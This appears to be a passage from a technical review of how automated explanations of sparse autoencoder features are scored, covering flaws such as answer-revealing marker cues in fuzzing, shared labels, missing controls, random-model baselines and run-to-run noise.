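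For BROAD, a model that wrote about food in natural proportions would mention saffron in about one text in a hundred, so coverage would be close to 0.01 and the Input score about 0.02. RIGHT would have a coverage of 0.82 and a score of 0.90 if the feature fired on almost none of the boundary texts. NARROW has perfect coverage. If half of its boundary texts mentioned saffron in other dishes, and the feature fired on 82% of those, its rejection would be 0.59 and its score 0.74, which is high for an explanation that accounts for 1% of the firing. A few boundary texts can show that an explanation is too narrow, but not how much of the firing it misses.

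On 100 features from a Gemma 2 model, DAFI's explanations had an Input score of 91.4%, against 78.3% for SAGE's. Both methods used about 0.8 million tokens per feature. Some of DAFI's lead may come from revising its explanations in response to the same score used in the comparison. The score rose from 82.1% to 91.4% during those revisions, so DAFI was slightly ahead of SAGE before them.

Liu and colleagues average coverage and rejection separately across features and then combine the two averages, which can also hide failures. If half the explanations had perfect coverage and no rejection and the other half had the reverse, the reported score would be 50%, even though each explanation would score zero on its own.

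### What generated text leaves out

*SAEExplainer* trains a model to write explanations and rewards it when text written from an explanation activates the feature. Its evaluation shows how much scores can depend on the content of the generated negatives, the texts that should leave the feature inactive. One measure subtracts the feature's average peak value on these negatives (*A*_low) from its average peak on texts that should activate it (*A*_high). A large gap is supposed to indicate sharp boundaries. The table compares the results with those for Neuronpedia's explanations on one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

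| | Neuronpedia | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| *A*_high | 19.01 | 28.72 |
| *A*_low | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Gap | 18.39 | 28.25 |
| Generative accuracy | 21% | 46% |
| Input score | 63% | 77% |

*A*_low is tiny for both, and no method's *A*_low exceeds 4% of its *A*_high in any of the six layers tested. The gap is therefore nearly equal to *A*_high. The inactive texts come from a prompt for neutral examples, and an SAE feature is inactive on almost any neutral text, whatever the explanation. Using near misses instead would make *A*_low more informative.

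*Generative accuracy* is a stricter version of generation scoring that counts a sentence only if it drives the feature above half its highest recorded value. An explanation passes the Input score used here, which is unrelated to DAFI's measure of the same name, if five texts meant to activate the feature have a higher average peak activation than five neutral ones. If the neutral texts all stay at zero, one weak response among the other five is enough to pass. This probably explains why 63% of the Neuronpedia explanations pass when only 21% of their sentences activate the feature strongly.

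Tests that use only positive examples have the same bias as precision. NARROW would do extremely well on generative accuracy, since every paella recipe with saffron activates the feature. *SAEExplainer*'s experiments provide some evidence of this bias. Choosing the most strongly activating explanation from ten candidates instead of two during training raised generative accuracy but lowered the score for describing the feature's effect on output. The paper attributes the decline to a narrower meaning.

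Generated text can also be too uniform. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a model learned to write texts that activate a given feature as strongly as possible. The estimated number of distinct texts was 2.2 among its eight samples per feature, compared with 2.9 among eight texts found by searching a corpus. Explanations written from the generated samples fitted 38% of other contexts in which the feature fired, while explanations written from corpus text fitted 71%.

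That experiment used generated text to write explanations, not to test them, but a test set with so little variety would leave the same gaps. The text lacked variety partly because the training rewarded only the single strongest text. An ordinary language model that first read 16 real examples wrote more varied text (3.4) than the corpus search found, so it seems worthwhile to show the test writer real firing contexts.

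It also seems wise to use one model to write the explanation and another to test it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced both DAFI's explanations and its main evaluation. A second model rechecked the judgements about outputs, but not the Input score. If a model's explanation leaves out the possibility that a feature might ignore "won't", its tests may leave out "won't" too.

### Whether the label identifies the feature

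An explanation can pass a test against near misses and still describe several features equally well. McCann calls this *descriptive collision*. In the set of 722 features labelled by experts, 82% share their label with at least one other feature. The set has 235 different labels, and 101 features are labelled "plural nouns". The average of 3.07 features per label understates the problem because it counts each label equally, and most labels occur only once. When each feature is counted equally instead, the published counts give an average of more than 20 features with the same label.

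McCann measures how far a label narrows down the choice of feature. With *N* features, of which *n*_*a* have label *a*:

resolution = log₂ *N* − Σ (*n*_*a* / *N*) × log₂ *n*_*a*

Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The 235 labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70%, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The percentage depends on the number of features. If the same 235 labels covered a million features, they could supply at most 7.9 of the 19.9 bits required, or 40%.

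These features may not be typical. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular and plural forms, and "plural nouns" alone accounts for a third of the missing information. McCann notes that the Gemma features collide more partly because so many come from the same conceptual area. A random sample of 722 features would probably collide less, though a complete SAE has many more features that could fit the same descriptions. The paper also gives inconsistent totals (470 features from one model and 277 from another, less one duplicate, make 746), but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

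McCann's main theoretical claim is that detection can't reveal collisions. The proof uses two features that fire on exactly the same test contexts and have the same explanation, so they must get the same score. This is true, but no description of the text could distinguish such features, so the explanation isn't at fault.

If the features fire on different contexts, a shared label can't be exactly right for both. Suppose one feature fires on the 500 mentions of saffron in recipes, another fires on the other 600 mentions, and both are labeled "mentions of saffron". The label's precision is 0.45 for the first feature and 0.55 for the second, so F1 on the full text would reveal the fault. Detection with random negatives would miss it, because the label's balanced accuracy is above 0.999 for both features. McCann's finding is largely the problem of breadth again, in a form that random negatives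 are especially bad at detecting.

### Two scores that penalise shared labels

McCann's *discrimination score* tests an explanation against specific other features:

1. Find the *k* features whose firing overlaps most with the target feature's, measured by the Jaccard index.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw *m* pairs of contexts. In each pair, only the target feature fires on one context and only the neighbour fires on the other.
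3. Give the judge the target's explanation and ask how likely the target is to fire on each context.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge gives the target's own context the higher probability.

This is neighbour scoring without the mislabelled contexts. For the feature that fires on saffron in recipes, "mentions of saffron" would score about 0.5 and "saffron in a recipe" would score close to 1. The published formula counts a tie as 0, so a judge that gave both contexts the same probability would produce a score of 0. Counting ties as half would correct this to 0.5.

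McCann estimates that testing an explanation against eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much work as a detection score. That looks too high, because 32 pairs require 64 judgements and the standard detection test already uses 200 contexts.

The score is undefined when two features always fire together, because there are no contexts to put in the pairs. It is also undefined when one feature fires only where the other does. The score therefore doesn't penalize exact duplicates, which seems right, but it also fails to penalize some cases where a general feature and a more specific one have the same label.

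The second proposal, *collision-adjusted detection*, needs no extra judgements. It divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features with the same label, so "plural nouns", which labels 101 features, would lose 99% of its score. This is much harder to defend, because analysing one more layer could lower the score of a correct explanation that hadn't changed. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on nearby layers are highly similar, so the same concept should often recur from layer to layer. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in two models, and more than half of the reused labels in McCann's data span at least two layers.

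The division also depends on exact wording. "Promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as different labels, so a language model could avoid the penalty by rephrasing. It would be fairer to count labels within a single layer and group those with the same meaning. Some features would still share a label, since ten features in one place are all labelled "she".

McCann did not run a language model judge or calculate either score from real judgements, so the scores' practical value is unknown. McCann predicts that machine-written explanations will collide even more often than expert labels, but this is uncertain because the expert labels average only three words. The experts sometimes recorded finer distinctions in separate notes, such as "algebra contexts" for one of the plural noun features, and the analysis leaves these notes out of the labels.

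*SAEExplainer* takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measures the share whose machine-written explanations are among the 10% most similar in meaning. If explanations had nothing to do with direction, this collision rate would be about 10%. For 2,000 features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations, 6.7% for those written by Claude and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's, so it depends a good deal on which model writes the explanations. But the test compares features that are far apart, so it is only weak evidence of whether an explanation separates a feature from its closest neighbours.

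Whether a shared label is a fault depends on its use. "Plural nouns" can correctly describe what activates a feature, even if it also describes 100 others. But the label is inadequate in a claim such as "the model uses its plural noun feature to choose the verb", because, as McCann says, the claim refers to one of 101 features.

### Reading similar features side by side

Two features can have different labels without being clearly distinct. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers examine a 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Their software picked out pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40 and displayed examples of both features together. The researchers looked for *incoherent splitting*, in which two features divide one concept at an arbitrary point.

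In one pair, the first feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second fired only on "state". The first seemed to cover every such word except "state". Each explanation looked faithful on its own, and the exception became visible only when the two were compared. Collision-adjusted detection would miss the problem because the labels differ. The discrimination score should do better, since "words beginning with 'sta'" fits the second feature's contexts as well as the first's. Adding "except 'state'" would correct the explanation but not the split itself, which is a fault of the SAE.

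Such splits appear to be rare. After a classifier extended the researchers' judgements to the whole SAE, their totals were 57, 18 and 42 features, or at most 0.35%. These are probably underestimates, because the individual researchers' results identified only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits in a reference set of 233 features. One of the paper's authors labelled that set with help from a language model. It contains many difficult cases and rests largely on one person's judgement, so the true rate remains uncertain.

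## Checking that the score depends on the explanation

A score also has a base rate, which is the score that the same test items would produce without a good explanation. In theory this base rate is 0.5 for balanced accuracy and 0 for correlation, but it can be much higher if the test is badly built. The table lists four controls that measure it, in the order to run them. Shuffled and generic explanations require only more calls to the judge. An explanation-free rule requires no judge, but someone has to study the code that built the items. The random-model control usually requires training another SAE.

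| Control | What changes | What it means if the control scores nearly as well |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanation | the explanation comes from another feature | the judge is not using the explanation, or the two features respond to similar text |
| Generic explanation | every feature gets the same fixed sentence | the test rewards what all the tested features have in common |
| Explanation-free rule | a rule that reads only the construction of the items replaces the judge | the items give the answers away, so a high score is not evidence for the explanation |
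| Random or untrained model | the features come from a network with random parts | the score cannot show that the model learned a concept, though the explanation may be correct |

### Shuffled and generic explanations

The shuffled control gives the judge a feature's own test items with an explanation written for a different feature. In a detection test by Chen, balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 with the real explanations to 0.504 with shuffled ones, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text. Two small open models of the same type failed the control. Their average correlations on OpenAI's simulation data were 0.012 and 0.000, and neither did significantly better with real explanations than with shuffled ones, so their scores contain no information about the explanations.

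An explanation can pass this control without being specific. Suppose BROAD ("text about food") is scored on a feature that fires on Olympic athletes. It fits about a tenth of the contexts where that feature fires and a tenth of those where it doesn't, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.50. On the saffron feature it scores 0.95, so it beats the control by as much as RIGHT ("mentions of saffron") does. The result also depends on which other feature is used. If that feature fired on cinnamon, BROAD would score about 0.95 there as well, even if the judge read every explanation carefully.

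The generic control can catch a problem that shuffling misses when the tested features have something in common. Suppose a researcher scores only features that fire in biology text, which makes up 1% of the corpus. With random negatives, "text about biology" scores at least 0.995 for every feature. Shuffled explanations could still score close to 0.5, because an explanation such as "names of enzymes" seldom fits a passage about bird migration. A researcher who ran only the shuffled control would credit the specific explanations for scores that one vague explanation could also get.

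Fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation, has a similar weakness. Suppose each firing context has one marker, on "saffron", and each non-firing context has four markers on random tokens, half of which are nouns, verbs or adjectives. A judge given the explanation "nouns, verbs and adjectives" would accept all the firing contexts and only one in 16 of the non-firing contexts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.97.

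The closest published test of a generic explanation seems to be one by Chen, who trained a small encoder to predict which tokens make a feature fire. Chen trained it on stored excerpts for 360 features and tested it on 100 others. The encoder reached a correlation of 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. It could therefore get about 83% of the score from patterns that hold across features.

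### Marker cues in fuzzing

An *explanation-free rule* can use token positions, markers and which excerpt a token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words themselves. Chen looked for such rules in public scoring data, including the 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, which cover 500 features of a GPT-2 SAE. A typical run has 20 firing contexts and five non-firing ones. Neuronpedia had not stored the markers, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code. The code also reproduced the stored order of the items in every run.

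The markers reveal the answers because the software places them differently in the two kinds of context:

- In a firing context, it marks every token whose value is at least 30% of the highest value in that context.
- In a non-firing context, it marks *n* tokens chosen by a random number generator. Here *n* is the average number of tokens per firing context with any value above zero, rounded up.

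Suppose the saffron feature has a value of 10 on "saffron", 2 on "rice" and 1 on "and". Only "saffron" reaches the 30% threshold, so a firing context gets one marker. Three tokens are active, so a non-firing context gets three. Anyone who knows this can answer every item by counting the markers.

In the stored runs, firing contexts had 1.9 markers on average and non-firing contexts had 3.6. The rule "answer yes unless the context has exactly *n* markers" had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language model judges. On 27 runs for features of a Gemma model, the rule scored 0.981 and the judges scored 0.794.

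The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Chen supplied *n*. Another rule doesn't need *n* and answers yes whenever a context has fewer markers than the largest number in the run. It reached 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 features, compared with 0.844 for the judges, but its result on the Gemma runs was inconclusive.

A rule's success doesn't show that the judges used the same cue. Chen checked whether they had by comparing firing contexts within the same run. Neither of the two main judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, was less likely to accept a firing context that had *n* markers. Gemini may have used a different cue, a marker on the middle token. The stored contexts are usually 17 tokens long and 91% of the firing ones peak on the ninth token, so the middle token of a firing context nearly always has a marker. Gemini accepted firing contexts without that marker 24 percentage points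 less often. For Llama the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. Contexts with an off-centre peak may be harder to judge, but then the difference for Llama should have been larger.

Delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring package, is more recent but has a similar fault. It always marks the same position in a non-firing context. A rule that checks only this position reached 0.978 on items that Chen built with Delphi's method. Such rules don't work on SAEBench because its detection task shows the judge no markers.

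### Splitting a correlation into two parts

In simulation, where the judge predicts a value for every token, the cue comes from mixing each neuron's strongest excerpts with random ones. Chen took 400 neurons from OpenAI's data and used each excerpt's true average as the prediction for every token in it. The mean correlation was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

A judge could not apply this prediction, because it uses the neuron's real values. Its score is the highest possible for any prediction that treats all the tokens in an excerpt alike. A simpler rule reaches most of that maximum without the real values. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first, and predicting 1 for those and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 never saw this order, so the order did not inflate the published scores.

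Chen shows how much of a simulation score comes from telling excerpts apart and how much from telling tokens apart. Each real value equals its excerpt's average plus a deviation from that average, and each predicted value splits in the same way. Deviations add up to zero within an excerpt, so they are uncorrelated with anything that is constant there. The correlation *r* therefore separates into two terms:

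*r* = *r*_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + *r*_b × η × η̂

Here *r*_w is the correlation between real and predicted deviations, and *r*_b is the correlation between real and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variance in the real values that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a prediction is constant within each excerpt, η̂ is 1 and the first term disappears, leaving *r*_b × η, which cannot exceed η.

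For a neuron with the average η of 0.288, only about 8% of the variance lies between excerpts. A judge that predicted that 8% exactly, without any information about individual tokens, could still beat GPT-4's average score.

The ceiling is lower for a feature that fires on isolated words. Suppose the saffron feature fires equally strongly on one token in each of five 64-token food excerpts, and on none in five random excerpts. Then η is 0.09, and BROAD could score no higher than that if it led a judge to predict the same value for every token in the food excerpts.

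An explanation can deserve credit for the second term, since naming the right topic should help a judge recognise the strongest excerpts. But a broad explanation can earn the same credit, so it matters how much of a score comes from this term, and a pooled score hides that. Jev averaged 0.197 on the 400 neurons with GPT-4's explanations, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from telling excerpts apart, and only 0.010 from telling tokens apart.

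### Removing the cues

To remove the marker cues, Chen gave each non-firing context the marker positions of a firing context of the same length. A rule that uses only the markers should then accept the same share of both groups, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.5. On the repaired items, the counting rule scored 0.499.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 on the original items and 0.001 lower on the repaired ones. The cues had evidently not been inflating its scores, but there had been no clear sign that Llama used a cue in the first place. Chen could not retest Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge that had shown clear signs of using one, because the provider had withdrawn it. A substitute, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the cues, although a quarter of its replies were unusable.

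Centred excerpts also let a simulator score well from token position alone. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.732 on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts. Chen cut new windows of 64 tokens with the feature's peak at a random position, and the same rule then scored 0.003. On these windows, Jev's score fell from 0.331 with real explanations to 0.013 with shuffled ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were clearly using the explanations.

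Rebuilding windows this way requires running the model with its start-of-text marker. Chen's recalculated values for the stored excerpts had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's of 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

Jev's score dropped from 0.478 on the stored excerpts to 0.331, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of the position cue. When Chen varied length and centring separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006.

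Chen does not show that published rankings are wrong. Across 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new windows and 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores. Paulo and colleagues had published fuzzing scores that differed by 0.03 between two SAEs of different sizes on Gemma 2 9B. Removing the marker cues changed the difference between the two SAEs in Llama's scores by only 0.004, though Llama had not reproduced the published order even with the cues in place.

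This evidence doesn't rule out harmful reordering in the rankings either. Chen planted a position cue in some of the data to see whether the test for harmful reordering would detect it, and the test never did. But the cue had barely changed the ranking, so it is still unknown how well the test would detect a real reordering.

### Features from random models

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still describe a feature that reflects nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores,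 but the random versions of the smaller models scored lower than the trained ones.

The score may be insensitive and would be high for almost anything. Or features of random models may really follow simple patterns in the text, which a short explanation can describe correctly.

Another control favours the second reading. Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input, so the inputs for two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. Scores fell to nearly chance. A random transformer, by contrast, still receives the same input vector every time a word occurs, and its random layers can preserve much of that regularity, so an SAE can then find a feature for a single word.

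The features fit this account. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In random models it was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens, while in trained models it spread more widely in later layers. Features with widely spread activity tended to score badly in random models, but some in trained models scored well, which suggests that a short explanation had captured something more abstract than a word.

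Some of the overlap may still arise because the tests are poor at detecting explanations that are too broad. One feature in an untrained Pythia model fired on "trainers" in all three examples that Heap and colleagues print. Its explanation covered people who train others, marks of measurement and various abbreviations. The explanation is much too broad, but random negatives would rarely reveal this.

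*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and made parts of the SAE random. Its headline comparison is an accuracy of 0.87 for the random baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, on 50 firing and 50 random sequences per feature. The baselines differ in how much they can learn:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps random directions for rebuilding the model's state, but the encoder still learns when each feature fires.
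- A *soft-frozen decoder* can move its directions slightly, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8 with their random starting points. One of these SAEs scored 0.88.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps random weights for deciding when features fire and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. In the version tested, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The near-tie therefore comes from SAEs that could still learn when to fire, and an explanation score measures only firing. Chanin (2026) shows this directly in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE left its SAEBench explanation score at 0.790. An SAE with random weights, tuned to have the same number of active features, scored 0.694.

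The score falls when the encoder is random, but only to 0.694. SAEBench counts how often the judge's answers match whether the feature fired, so the chance level depends on the mix of firing and non-firing items. The random SAE's score is a better baseline than an assumed 0.5.

The two readings thus apply to different experiments. By construction, explanation scores do not depend on the decoder, whereas the random transformers seem to contain many features that are easy to describe. F1 on the full text would not separate trained from random models either, nor should it. If a feature fires only on "trainers", the explanation "the word 'trainers'" should get a perfect score whether or not the model is trained. To claim that the model learned a concept, a researcher needs evidence beyond the score, such as a clear gap over the random control or an intervention on the model's output.

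In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (2026), Paulo and Belrose score features without writing explanations, because a low explanation score could be due to either the feature or its explanation.

### How far the settings move a score

Controls run on one set of items don't show how much a score would change with another set. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the effects of the pipeline's settings and the SAE's design on scores, using about 250 features per experiment from each of two language models. The settings were the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, the settings accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for every metric and both language models.

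For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The design's share was highest, at 11%, for detection on the larger model, where the choice of text accounted for 50%. Some of the effect of text may be genuine, since a feature can behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. That is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement they also found between two collections of general web text.

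Averages can hide this instability. Mean detection scores on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, but the ten best-scoring features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another no more than expected by chance. A researcher who picks the top features for closer study could get a different list after every draw.

High reliability would not have shown that the score depends on the explanation either. Chen points out that a cue present in every setting adds no variation, so this kind of study cannot detect it.

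An average score over many features can be stable. Chanin ran the SAEBench explanation score five times on one SAE, each time with 1,000 random features, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.004. To compare two SAEs scored once each, Chanin multiplies this by 3.93, which allows for the noise in both scores and for estimating the standard deviation from only five repeats. A gap smaller than 0.016 is therefore not reliable evidence of a difference.

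*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 200 features. Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010 with that many features. If the noise in *Sanity Checks* was similar, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 was only about twice its standard error.

These figures cover the noise in scoring but not the random variation between training runs of an SAE. Chanin also trained four slightly different designs three times each, and the explanation score did not reliably distinguish the designs, given how much it varied between runs. Comparing similar SAEs therefore requires several training runs of each, as well as repeated scoring.

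### Reporting a score beside its controls

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. The judge must beat the best rule that ignores the explanation, on the same items, when given the real explanation, and must fail to beat it when given a shuffled one. The researcher should choose the set of rules beforehand, because a rule picked afterwards from a long list will look better than it is.

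Chen's results on the randomly cut windows show what such a report can look like:

| Simulation score, 49 features | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Part from telling tokens apart | 0.285 |
| Part from telling excerpts apart | 0.045 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Best single position for all features, chosen afterwards | 0.015 |
| True average of each excerpt (ceiling, not a rule) | 0.166 |

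A full report would add a row for a generic explanation and, if the report makes claims about what the model learned, a row for random features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training its three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE under study, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. The frozen encoder is the most informative of the three for explanation scores. The report should also give the number of features, the number of random draws and the spread across those draws.

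The generic explanation should be as specific as the features' shared topic allows. For a set of food features, "text about food" is a much harder control to beat than "text written in words". With random negatives, "text about food" ties with RIGHT for the saffron feature, so naming the spice does not raise the score on such a test.
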